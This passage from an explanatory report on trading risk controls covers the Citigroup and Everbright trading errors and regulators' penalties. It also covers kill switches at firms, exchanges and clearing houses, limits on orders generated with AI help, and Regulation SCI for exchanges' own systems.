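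The desk had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, the desk raised the percentage from 5 to 15, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders. The change was defensible, because a limit that keeps tripping in a volatile market is of little use, but the firm had no date or condition for restoring the old level.

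Within 11 days Citigroup introduced a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the single-stock limit from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the daily-volume block, and reset the price control to 5 per cent. The basket limit would have stopped an order for $444 billion, but it is still about 70 times the size of the intended trade. A mistaken $3 billion basket, spread evenly over 349 stocks, would come to less than $9 million a stock, so it would pass both value limits, and only the warnings or the daily-volume block might catch it.

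The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. The total, about £61.6 million, was more than the trading loss. Both fines include a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses from April 2018 to May 2022, which both the PRA and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly raised. It was the PRA's first penalty under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

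### Testing and review

Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time. The PRA criticised it for never testing a trade's path through all of them. Such a test could have exposed gaps in the controls and shown how a bad order moved from one system to the next. It could also have included a missing data feed, the fault that disabled the most useful warning.

ESMA expects firms to test a control before they start using it, after a major change to the algorithm behind it, and after an incident or market shift that casts doubt on it. It also recommends a test whenever a threshold changes. Firms should record how often each block triggers and use the figures in their reviews. If a soft block triggers many times a day and traders always override it, the limit is probably too low, or else traders have stopped reading the warning. If a block never triggers, it may not work or the trading may have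 been free of errors, so the firm has to send test orders through the system to find out whether the block works.

Rule 15c3-5 requires a documented review at least once a year. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for this certificate. The requirement makes a named person responsible, but the certificate is reliable only if the tests are adequate. Liquidnet's chief executive signed certificates in 2020 and 2023, although the firm knew by 2020 that its system could not add up customers' orders. The chief executive signed none in 2021 or 2022. The firm began adequate tests only in 2022, and these identified the fault.

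The EU's version is an annual self-assessment, which should go through RTS 6 article by article. Risk managers lead it, internal auditors, if the firm has them, review it, and senior management approves it. Going article by article may make it harder for a firm to claim general compliance while leaving out a particular control.

A US settlement in 2026 shows that a firm can find a fault, promise to correct it and still leave it in place. TD Securities (USA) settled with the exchange Nasdaq Texas over controls that were weak between November 2021 and April 2026. It inherited many of them from Cowen & Company, a broker that merged into it in December 2024. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* names the firms, and FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives the thresholds.

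One control blocked orders above a set percentage of the stock's average daily volume over 20 days. The firm had set the limit at 500 per cent, so in a stock that normally traded 1 million shares a day, it would have blocked only orders for more than 5 million. The firm later cut the limit to 30 per cent, or 300,000 shares in the same example. Another control allowed prices up to 5 per cent away from the market for stocks above $50, although the exchange's guideline for an erroneous trade was 3 per cent. An order could pass the firm's check and still produce a trade that the exchange might cancel.

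Cowen also failed to apply its price check to orders that clients had amended electronically, so a client could submit an order at a sensible price and then change it to a bad one. Until July 2025, the firm had no proper system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. Cowen had settled with four regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the daily-volume control and the overrides, and had told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. According to FindKnowDo, it had not fixed them, and the exchange treated this as an aggravating factor. The fine was only $85,000, or $225,000 with a related case, which gives a large firm little financial reason to fix such problems quickly.

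### Limits on orders that AI helps to generate

Some firms now use AI to produce trading signals, which are predictions or instructions about what to buy and sell. Conventional software then turns the signals into orders, often with no person involved. According to ESMA, the methods in use include reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI.

According to the briefing, firms should set their limits with the full range of possible signals in mind and consider whether the technology is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If it is not, a firm may see a harmless signal in a test and a different one in the market under identical conditions. Past behaviour is then a weaker guide to how large or frequent the orders might become.

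ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the trading algorithms work, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so most of the detailed requirements come from the trading rules.

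ESMA does not prescribe tighter limits for orders that begin with an AI signal. A hard block on price, size or total exposure works the same way whatever produced the order, so it can stop a bad order even if nobody at the firm understands the signal behind it. It does not protect against a poor signal whose orders all stay within the limits.

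## Shutting down a firm's own trading in an emergency

When bad orders get past a firm's limits, its staff have to notice them, decide to stop trading, block new orders and cancel those still open at the exchanges. Cancelling open orders achieves little while a faulty program keeps sending new ones, so the firm should block new orders first or do both at once. Staff can look for the cause after the orders have stopped.

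The firm then has to tell the exchanges and others affected, and deal with the shares it has already bought or sold, which it may keep, sell gradually or hedge. At that point it knows something about prices that other investors do not. In August 2013 the Chinese brokerage Everbright Securities stopped a faulty program within about two minutes, then received a record fine, largely because of how it hedged the shares.

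### What the European and US rules require

In the EU, Article 12 of RTS 6 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all venues, including orders from its clients. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, since without that information it could only cancel everything.

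Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, and Article 15 contains the repeated execution throttle. Those two provisions would have mattered more at Knight than Article 12, because the router's orders quickly became trades, leaving few to cancel.

According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can combine several switches with written procedures instead of using a single button for all its systems. One decision must still lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

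Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders, and its systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds of trading would have cost less than $1 million. The response must come "as soon as possible", but the article sets no fixed deadline for it.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor its trading. The independent monitors must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions, because a trader may be reluctant to abandon a profitable strategy or admit a mistake. ESMA says the head of the trader's own desk is not independent enough, and that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

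The US market access rule does not mention a kill switch. The automatic checks it requires can block new orders but do not cancel orders already at an exchange. In its case against Knight, however, the SEC treated the firm's lack of clear guidance on when to disconnect a system as a breach of the rule's general duty to manage risk.

US firms therefore need a way to stop trading, but have more freedom in designing it than EU firms do. The EU's approach makes it easier for supervisors to find a gap before an accident, because they can ask a firm to show that it can withdraw its orders.

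### Who can stop trading, and how much

An automatic stop acts faster than a person, who may hesitate, but it can respond only to something the firm has chosen to measure. A person can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated. The EU throttle combines the two by disabling the strategy automatically and requiring a designated member of staff to turn it back on.

Even a fairly slow human decision can be valuable when a fault lasts a long time. If someone at Knight had disconnected the router two minutes after the open, the firm would have lost about $20 million, assuming it lost money at the average rate.

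The firm also has to choose how much to stop. ESMA describes a range of responses, from stopping one algorithm in a single instrument, market or client account to withdrawing from the market altogether. A narrow stop does less harm to the firm's other business. Disconnecting its router, for example, would have interrupted only a small part of Knight's trading.

A narrow stop works only if staff know where the orders are coming from, and Knight's staff did not at first. A firm can prepare by setting a time limit. If nobody has found the source after, say, one minute, staff stop everything that could be responsible.

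RTS 6 requires a written policy on using the switch. Compliance staff must have either direct access to it or contact at all times with someone who does, though relying on contact delays the response by at least the time of a phone call. RTS 6 does not specify who may use the switch without approval.

Letting more people stop trading makes a stop faster but also makes a mistaken one more likely. One compromise is to match each person's power to their job, so that a trader can stop an algorithm, a risk monitor can stop a desk, and a few named people on each shift can stop all of the firm's trading. None of them should need permission to stop, but restarting should require a second person's approval. If an algorithm comes from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

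### The cost of a false stop

A mistaken stop, like a limit that is too low, can leave a firm with a half-finished trade. Suppose the firm is buying the 180 stocks held by a fund so that it can exchange them for fund units and sell the units at a higher price. If the switch cancels the last 90 purchases, the firm holds 90 stocks that it cannot exchange, and it loses money if their prices fall. Cancelling every order also removes those that would have reduced the firm's risk, such as a sale meant to close an existing position.

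A shutdown also cuts off the firm's customers, possibly while prices are falling and they most want to sell. If the firm is a large market maker, other investors may find fewer buyers and sellers. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. A separate connection that accepts only risk-reducing trades would be one solution.

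These costs are a reason to prefer narrow stops, but they seldom justify waiting when a position is growing quickly. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Even if its staff had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the orders were mistakes, each minute of waiting would have had an expected cost of about $1 million.

### Everbright Securities, August 2013

Everbright's strategic investment department traded on price differences between an exchange-traded fund and the 180 Shanghai stocks it tracked. The department's trader had a limit of 80 million yuan (about $13 million) for 16 August 2013. The first batches of orders that morning were each worth no more than 2 million yuan, according to Zhang Qiang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case that summarises the firm's own review.

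Shortly after 11 a.m. the trader wanted to resend orders for 24 stocks and asked a programmer how the "resend" function worked. According to Ouyang Liangyi in *光大乌龙指*, the programmer pressed the button while demonstrating it. The software called the wrong function and ordered 24 complete baskets of stocks, each worth about 1 billion yuan. Everbright had never tested the function.

A second fault let the orders reach the market, because the system that sent them did not properly check them against the available funds. The software generated 26,082 orders in two seconds. They were worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.84 billion), nearly 300 times the trader's limit, and 7.27 billion yuan of them were executed.

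The times below come from Zhang and from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The orders reach the exchange, and within two minutes the Shanghai Composite Index stands 5.96 per cent above the previous close |
| 11:07 | The exchange phones Everbright; the trader cancels orders, shuts down the software that generates them and begins to hedge |
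| 11:15 to 11:30 | The index, which had fallen back, rises again as rumours of good news spread |
| 11:40 to 12:40 | Senior managers decide to hedge the remaining shares |
| 12:00 | Everbright tells the exchange that its trading system may be at fault |
| 12:42 | Everbright asks the exchange to suspend its own shares, while its board secretary denies reports of a mistaken order |
| 13:00 | The market reopens after lunch and Everbright continues hedging |
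| 14:19 | Everbright announces the fault (14:24 in Zhang's account) |

The trader reacted quickly but too late. Everbright had used a type of order that trades immediately at the five best prices and automatically cancels any remainder, so there was probably little left to withdraw. A five-second alert would also have arrived after the software had generated its last order. Only a working pre-trade control could have prevented the damage from such a short burst.

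According to Everbright's review, the trader switched off the software, but Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) reports that staff had to cut the power. Cutting the power is a poor substitute for a kill switch because it stops new orders but may not cancel those already at the exchange.

### The undisclosed hedging

Everbright now held 7.27 billion yuan of unwanted shares, whose prices its own orders had raised. To protect itself, it sold 7,130 stock index futures contracts, a position that gains value when the index falls. It sold all but 253 of the contracts in the afternoon, when it also exchanged some of the shares for fund units and sold the units for about 1.9 billion yuan.

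The market was open for about 100 minutes between the trader's shutdown and the announcement. During that time, other investors did not know that a software fault had caused the jump. Under Shanghai's rules, those who bought shares could not sell them until the next trading day, whereas Everbright could immediately reduce its risk using futures and fund units. The index closed down 0.64 per cent, and Ouyang estimated that small investors who had bought near the top lost more than 4 per cent.

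The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) ruled that the afternoon hedging was insider trading. It confiscated 87.21 million yuan in illegal gains and fined the firm 436 million, a total of 523 million yuan and the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a securities firm, according to Xinhua's *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading* (2013). It also barred the firm from trading for its own account, except in fixed-income securities.

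The regulator banned four managers from the industry for life and fined them 600,000 yuan each. It also fined the board secretary 200,000 yuan for misleading the public. The penalties became final that November, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). Investors also sued, and a decade later theirs was still the only successful claim for insider-trading losses in China, according to Bao's *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作* (2023).

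Yang Jianbo, one of the four managers and the head of the department, challenged the penalty in court. He said he had reported the error to the exchange and the CSRC's Shanghai office before asking traders to hedge (Cai 2014, *Former Everbright exec goes to court*). Two Beijing courts rejected his case. Shine's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator* covers the second ruling.

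Yang's position has some merit, because hedging is a normal way to limit a loss and the department's own rules called for it after a system fault. A firm that announces its error before hedging also invites others to trade against it. But a private report to the authorities did not help the investors who were buying what Everbright was selling.

### Why the firm has to tell others

The Shanghai exchange had identified Everbright's account by 11:06, but it could not tell whether the orders were a mistake because each one complied with its rules on price and size. When it called the firm, the managers and compliance head it reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain the orders. The exchange then repeatedly pressed Everbright to make an announcement, because it felt unable to publish one itself without confirmed facts.

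Everbright could have disclosed the problem much earlier. It eventually announced little more than that the department had experienced a problem with its trading system and was investigating, which was close to what it had told the exchange at noon. If it had published this before the market reopened at 1 p.m., it could have hedged in the afternoon without hiding the cause of the jump.

An emergency procedure should cover whom to call as well as how to stop. The firm needs to tell the exchange which orders are wrong, the clearing house whether it can pay for its trades, and customers whether their orders are still active. If the error has moved prices, the firm also needs to tell the public before it trades on that information.

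A firm that can reach its trading venue promptly can also use the venue as a backup. EU venues must be able to suspend a member or cancel its open orders at the member's request, according to the rule text published by Better Regulation. RTS 6 requires a firm to ensure that regulators, venues and clearing houses can always reach the staff who monitor its trading, and to test these lines of contact periodically, including outside trading hours.

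### Signs of a weak procedure

An emergency procedure is better if staff disconnect as soon as a set condition is met, such as an unexplained position above a certain size, and diagnose the problem afterwards. Knight's failed attempt to repair its router while it was live showed the weakness of trying to find the cause first.

Another warning sign is that nobody can name who would make the decision, or who would handle communication, at a particular moment, such as during lunch or when a manager is away. Everbright's board secretary apparently knew nothing about the error when denying it, although other managers had spent the previous hour discussing how to hedge it.

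Some systems may also not be connected to the switch. Chen (2013) reported that Everbright's internal risk controls had never covered its strategic investment department, whose trading software had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days. Firms should check that each new system is connected to the switch before using it to trade.

A kill switch that works when volumes are low may fail when a faulty program floods the firm's systems. RTS 6 requires firms to stress test the kill switch and the monitoring systems every year, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting after any change to the switch's logic.

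Testing at twice the previous peak may still be too little, since a program stuck in a loop can send far more orders than the firm ever would in normal business. The tests must also not disturb the live system, but tests on a copy may miss how the copy differs from the real servers, such as the old code on Knight's eighth server.

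## Cutting one firm off at the exchange or the clearing house

If a firm's own limits and kill switch both fail, an exchange can still refuse the firm's new orders and cancel those waiting to trade. The exchange runs its own software, so the fault that disabled the firm's controls is unlikely to affect it. But an exchange sees only the trading on its own market, while the clearing house sees nearly all of a firm's trades across markets, though only after they are complete.

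Exchanges had some tools of this kind before Knight's failure. Nasdaq had offered its members optional checks on their orders since 2002, and the SEC approved a similar NYSE service in 2009, according to Nasdaq's *A Proposed Rule Change to Add a Risk Management Tool* (2014). But exchanges had no agreed point at which to cut a firm off. Without one, NYSE officials reportedly phoned Knight several times on 1 August 2012 while its losses grew.

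### The 2012 proposal

The Industry Working Group proposed the following procedure that September.

1. The firm and the exchange set a limit for each of the firm's connections, which they can combine into a larger one.
2. From the open, the exchange tracks the firm's peak net notional exposure. This measure counts long and short positions alike, so $600 long in one stock and $400 short in another make $1,000.
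3. The exchange sends an automatic alert when exposure reaches set percentages of the limit.
4. The firm finds out why its exposure is so high. If the trading is genuine, it can raise the limit.
5. If exposure goes over the limit, the exchange shuts down the firm's trading session.
6. The exchange reconnects the firm only after an authorised person there has confirmed by voice that it is ready, and the exchange has accepted this.

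The limits would have been mandatory for every broker-dealer that belonged to an exchange. The exchanges could have adjusted them on busy days to avoid false alarms. The group behind the letter included Citigroup, Virtu and Getco, trading firms that would have been subject to the limits.

A net measure suits a market maker, which buys and sells the same stocks all day. Its total trading grows steadily, but its position in each stock should stay fairly small, so it can accept a tight limit. However, a net limit could miss a faulty program that buys and sells the same stock over and over, losing a little each time, because the firm's net exposure would hardly change.

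A limit on the number of trades would catch that fault. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) described the kill switch as a cap on how many trades a firm could make in a given period. Knight's router, at roughly 1,500 trades a second, might well have exceeded such a cap before it exceeded a dollar limit. The Working Group listed volume-based triggers for further study.

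It also discussed whether every market should have to provide drop copies, which are duplicate reports of a firm's trades sent separately from its main trading connection. A firm can compare them with its own records, and they keep arriving even if its main system has a fault. Knight's risk monitor fell behind when trading was heavy, so an independent count of the firm's positions would have been useful.

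### The gap between exchanges

If ten exchanges each give a firm a limit of $500 million, the firm can build up $5 billion before the last exchange cuts it off, because its router can send orders to the remaining exchanges each time it reaches a limit. At Knight's average rate, this would have taken about 34 minutes and cost nearly $350 million, ten times the loss under a single $500 million limit.

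The Working Group left off-exchange trading out of the proposal because the market access rule already required the broker-dealers that run other venues to have similar controls.

Separate limits can also stop a firm that has taken no risk. If it buys $300 million of shares at one exchange and sells the same shares at another, it has no position left, but each exchange records an exposure of $300 million. Firms that trade this way need generous limits at every exchange, which makes the total across exchanges even larger.

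As a partial answer, the Working Group suggested that an exchange that cuts off a firm should notify the other exchanges confidentially. It acknowledged that this needed more work, since not every firm is a member of every exchange. The other exchanges would also have to decide whether to cut the firm off themselves, perhaps before anyone knew what was wrong.

### What the US exchanges built

At the SEC's roundtable on 2 October 2012, all the panellists discussing errors supported kill switches but did not agree on a design, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Progress was slow until a software fault halted trading in all Nasdaq-listed stocks for three hours in August 2013. The next month the SEC's new chair, Mary Jo White, called in the heads of the exchanges and told them to offer kill switches, according to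 a Reuters report excerpted in Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014).

Nasdaq planned to introduce its free, optional kill switch on 1 March 2014. Each firm set a limit on the net value of completed trades under one market participant identifier, and could change it during the day. Nasdaq e-mailed the firm when it had used 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the limit. Above 100 per cent, Nasdaq blocked new orders under that identifier and cancelled the open ones. The firm then had to explain what had triggered the switch and why it was safe to reconnect.

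If several trading desks shared an identifier, using the switch to stop a fault at one desk would cut off all of them. Nasdaq also could not cancel orders for the opening auction in the two minutes before the market opened, or for the closing auction in the last ten minutes of the day, because its rules did not allow anyone to withdraw auction orders then.

DTCC's *Market Structure Risk Controls*, a 2021 industry report, suggests that kill switches were not widely available until 2020. That year the NYSE, Cboe and Nasdaq groups, which together ran 12 of the 17 US stock exchanges, introduced a more uniform set of controls, including limits on the size and value of single orders, limits on a firm's total trading, and a kill switch.

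The NYSE's version is Rule 7.19, described in the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Its Rules* (2020). A firm can set a daily credit limit and choose in advance whether, if it exceeds the limit, the exchange will send a warning, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel open ones. The rule also provides a separate kill switch, which the exchange uses only when instructed by the firm or its authorised clearing firm. A firm that chose warnings alone would therefore need someone to notice the warning and tell the exchange to use the kill switch.

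The NYSE's credit limit is gross, meaning it adds purchases to sales, and it includes open orders. It would catch a program that kept buying and selling the same stock. But the total rises all day, so a firm that normally trades $2 billion by the close has to set its limit above $2 billion. A fault at the open could then use up the whole limit before the exchange acted. In 2024 the NYSE filed an amendment with separate limits for open orders and completed trades, both still gross, according to rule text published by the SEC.

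The same rule prevents a firm from avoiding its overall limit by splitting its trading. If an identifier has a $500 million limit and two groups of orders under it reach $250 million each, the exchange acts on both groups, even if each has its own $500 million limit.

Cboe's exchanges, then called Bats, adopted optional controls in 2017. NYSE National, a smaller exchange in the NYSE group, widened its own controls in 2023 by copying settings already available at Cboe, Nasdaq and two newer exchanges, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The additions included checks for duplicate orders and for orders that were large compared with a stock's average daily volume.

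Some traders would avoid a check that slowed their orders even slightly. NYSE National therefore sends every order through the checks, whether or not the firm has set any limits. It estimated the delay at well under a millionth of a second. Hyannis Port Research, a company that sells risk controls, objected that this slowed its customers' orders for a service they had not chosen. The exchange's approach seems safer, because it removes a commercial reason for going without limits.

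All of these stock exchange controls are optional, and none satisfies the market access rule on its own. However, NYSE Arca requires its options market makers to use controls based on their trading activity, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Adds Safety Nets to Trading Risk Rules*.

### Clearing firms and their clients

Many broker-dealers pay a clearing firm, which is a member of the clearing house, to settle their trades. The clearing firm must complete those trades if the broker-dealer cannot, so it can lose heavily from a broker-dealer's faulty program and has good reason to want a limit on that program.

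The exchange tools of 2014 did not show clearing firms their clients' limits. Under the NYSE's 2020 rule, a client can allow its clearing firm to see its limits, set them, or both. If the client caps the value of a single order at $20 million and the clearing firm caps it at $15 million, the exchange rejects any order above $15 million. When a daily credit limit is exceeded, the firm that set it also determines whether the exchange warns, blocks or cancels.

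An authorised clearing firm can also order the exchange to use the kill switch. The client can agree in advance to have its access restored only with the clearing firm's consent, which stops a client under pressure from reconnecting too soon.

All these powers depend on the client's permission. A clearing firm has some leverage to get that permission, since it can refuse to handle the client's trades without it. A broker-dealer that clears its own trades has no outside clearing firm to press it, so only its own staff set its limits.

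### The EU's kill functionality

EU trading venues have less choice, because *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires every venue that allows algorithmic trading to have a "kill functionality". The venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it cannot cancel them itself, when there are erroneous duplicate orders, and when the venue or its regulator has suspended the member.

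The venue must also be able to suspend a member on its own initiative, or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. The clearing house can also ask, if its rules allow it. RTS 7 does not require a clearing firm to have the client's permission to make the request, whereas the NYSE does.

The venue must also cap the number of orders each member sends per second and reject any order whose price, value or volume is outside set bounds. It can let a larger order through if the member asks, but only as a temporary exception. The venue must monitor members' orders in real time, individually and in total, and raise alerts within five seconds.

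These rules would have given a venue several ways to stop Knight's router, but they do not require a limit on a member's total exposure. RTS 7 leaves controls on completed trades to each venue's judgement. The required limits on single orders would not have caught the router's small orders, so a venue would have had to rely on its cap on order rates or on staff responding to an alert.

Members must also test their connections to the venue before using a new or substantially changed system. The tests include cancel-on-disconnect, a function that withdraws a firm's open orders if its connection fails. If a firm had to cut the power to a faulty program, as Everbright reportedly did, the venue would remove any orders left behind, but the function has no effect while a faulty program stays connected.

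| Control | Is it mandatory? | Who sets the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group's proposal, 2012 | Yes, for all member firms | The firm, with the exchange | The exchange shuts down the session |
| Nasdaq kill switch, 2014 | No | The firm | Nasdaq blocks new orders and cancels open ones |
| NYSE daily credit limit, 2020 | No | The firm, or a clearing firm it authorises | A warning, a block, or a block with cancellation |
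| Order limits under RTS 7 | Yes | The venue | The venue rejects the order |
| Kill functionality under RTS 7 | Yes, for venues | No set limit | The venue cancels the member's open orders |

In April 2025 ESMA sent the Commission a new draft of RTS 7, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers* (2025). The draft's new requirements concern circuit breakers. The 2017 regulation was still in force in September 2026.

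### A single limit at the clearing house

The clearing house is the natural place for a control that covers all exchanges, because it receives trades from every exchange and from other venues. In 2012 the Working Group recommended studying whether DTCC's clearing subsidiaries could eventually run such a control. The main obstacle was that trade information reached them late. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) had asked the SEC in 2006 for a rule requiring trade reports in close to real time, and in 2008 it had proposed guaranteeing trades sooner. The SEC was still considering both proposals when Knight failed.

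NSCC introduced a service called Limit Monitoring in 2014. It compares each member's trades, and those of the firms the member clears for, with limits set in advance, and sends an alert if the trading looks unusual. Members have to use it, and it covers much more of the market than any exchange does. But it only sends alerts, so someone at the firm still has to stop the trading.

DTCC's 2021 report repeated the Working Group's three main recommendations almost word for word, including the study of a consolidated control. This repetition suggests that the industry had made little progress on the idea in nine years. The report proposed consolidating limits across the exchange groups as a step towards a "Credit Hub", and described ways to extend limits to off-exchange trading.

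Under one proposal, two firms would agree on a dollar limit for trades that one reports to NSCC on the other's behalf. NSCC would hold back any trades above the limit and reject them if the firms had not raised it by the end of the day. This would protect the clearing house but not undo the trades. The buyer and seller would presumably have to settle them without NSCC's guarantee, so part of the risk would move to whoever had traded with the faulty firm.

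In another proposal, alternative trading systems would check each order against the same limits before matching it. This would be more useful against a runaway router because it would prevent the trade. DTCC said both ideas needed further discussion and possibly regulatory approval.

The exchanges' limits were still separate in February 2023, when NYSE National wrote that its tools covered only the exchanges in its own group. It contrasted these tools with products from companies such as Hyannis Port Research, which track a firm's risk across all markets. DTCC does not appear to have launched a Credit Hub since then. A US firm that wants one limit on all its trading still has to build or buy one.

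A control at the clearing house would be worth having even if it received trades a minute late. At Knight's average rate of loss, that delay would have cost about $10 million, a small sum compared with the final loss. A mistaken stop is a larger concern, because it would shut a firm out of every market at once. The people running the control would need to be very sure of their data, or begin with a short block that they could quickly reverse.

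### Limits set too high

Firms have little desire to cut themselves off from the market, so they may choose limits they will never reach. Markets Media's *Stronger Trading Safeguards Needed* reported this concern about the NYSE's first kill switch proposal, filed in December 2013. The NYSE replied that letting firms define their own limits was a way to balance that concern against the wide support for kill switches.

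The NYSE's later rule suggests that the critics were partly right. The exchange expects its designated market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks, to set credit limits high enough never to trigger a block, and to reinstate themselves promptly if a limit does trigger one. It expects this because a blocked market maker cannot use its own orders to help open or close trading in its stocks. But a limit set too high to trigger offers little protection against a fault.

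Even a $1 billion limit on Knight's total position would have prevented most of the firm's loss. The same limit applied separately at ten exchanges would have allowed a total of $10 billion, more than Knight's entire position, and might never have stopped the router. Setting limits high and applying them exchange by exchange weakens protection more than either does alone.

Requiring every firm to set a limit would not solve the problem if the firm could choose any figure. An exchange could instead base the limit on the firm's record, for example by setting it at twice the firm's highest exposure in the past year and asking for reasons before raising it. The Working Group's plan for the firm and the exchange to set limits together would have allowed this, but the voluntary tools leave the decision to the firm.

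### When the cut-off itself causes trouble

A mistaken cut-off by an exchange does the same harm as a firm's own mistaken stop. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the brokerage TD Ameritrade, said at the 2012 roundtable that an automatic switch could "destabilize" the market it was supposed to protect. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* reports that he argued exchanges and market makers should, in some cases, keep a "human discussion" about unusual trading.

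Cutting off a firm is most dangerous when many others depend on it. If the NYSE had cut off all of Knight, it would have had to find another official market maker for hundreds of stocks at once. Cutting off only the router would have avoided this, provided the router did not share an identifier with Knight's other business.

But discussion takes time, and it achieves little if the firm's staff do not know what is wrong, as at Knight. An exchange could set a deadline for the conversation and cut the firm off if nobody there had explained the orders within, say, two minutes of the first call.

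Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, rejected a suggestion at the roundtable that stopping was a "commercial" decision for each firm. Other investors can lose money if a faulty firm keeps trading, so it is reasonable for an exchange to have a say. She also asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch would be better than one that adjusted to conditions. The panellists valued simplicity but wanted several layers of thresholds and time to explain before a cut-off.

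The tools built since then partly address these concerns. A firm gets warnings before it reaches its limit, and the NYSE lets it choose a block that leaves its existing orders in place. But the NYSE accepts only cancellations from a blocked firm, with no exception for trades that would reduce its risk, so the firm has to go to another exchange to close a position. The gap between exchanges helps here, because a firm cut off by mistake can still hedge elsewhere. A single limit at the clearing house would remove that option unless it let through orders that reduced the firm's positions.

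## Preparing the exchange's own systems for failure

An exchange can cut off a faulty firm or halt a stock only while its own computers work. A credit limit depends on software that adds up a firm's trades as they happen, and a pause in one stock depends on a message reaching every other venue. A failure in the exchange's computers can also halt trading that would otherwise have continued, as happened at Nasdaq in August 2013 and at the NYSE in July 2015.

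The main US rule on exchanges' own systems is Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted on 19 November 2014. It replaced a voluntary inspection programme from 1989. The SEC's reasons included the flash crash, hackers who entered Nasdaq's networks in 2011, a software bug that disrupted the exchange operator BATS's sale of its own shares in 2012, and a fault at Nasdaq that delayed the first trades in Facebook. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), a proposal to amend the rule, recounts this history.

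### Nasdaq's data feed, August 2013

At 12:14 p.m. on 22 August 2013, Nasdaq halted trading in every stock it lists. The fault was in the securities information processor, which Nasdaq ran on behalf of all the exchanges and which combines prices and trades from every venue into one public feed. Nasdaq said a week later that another exchange, NYSE Arca, had connected and disconnected more than 20 times that day and sent a stream of quotes with the wrong stock symbols. The traffic exceeded the processor's capacity, and a hidden software flaw then kept the backup from taking over properly.

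Nasdaq fixed the technical fault in about 30 minutes, but trading did not fully resume until 3:25 p.m., more than three hours after the halt. Nasdaq spent the rest of the time testing the system and arranging the restart with other exchanges and brokers. A faster repair would have saved little time unless these organisations had also agreed in advance how to reopen.

Other exchanges could still match orders, but Nasdaq's halt applied to them too, and without the feed investors could not have compared prices across venues. Having many venues gave no protection because they all relied on the same processor for Nasdaq-listed stocks. Stocks listed on the NYSE kept trading because a different processor carried their prices.

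### Who has to comply

Regulation SCI covers all the main stock and options exchanges, FINRA, the clearing houses and the processors that run the public price feeds. It also covers alternative trading systems that handle either at least 1 per cent of the dollar volume in all listed stocks, or at least 5 per cent in any one stock and 0.25 per cent overall. A system must meet one of these tests in four of the previous six months, and has six months to comply after it first does so, according to *Regulation SCI* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

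The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) counted 48 organisations covered by Regulation SCI, only eight of them alternative trading systems. In December 2020 the SEC had provided for "competing consolidators", companies that would sell rival versions of the combined price feed, and extended the regulation to the larger ones. Competing consolidators could reduce the market's dependence on a single processor, but in 2024 the larger ones did not yet have to comply.

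The SEC chose not to include ordinary broker-dealers in Regulation SCI in 2014, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. An alternative trading system with 1 per cent of the market therefore has to follow the rule, but a firm like Knight, with about 10 per cent, does not. One argument for the distinction is that a broker's customers can take their orders elsewhere, whereas nobody can replace a clearing house or a listing exchange at short notice. However, Knight's router had disrupted trading in dozens of stocks by the time its customers went elsewhere.

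### Identifying and testing systems

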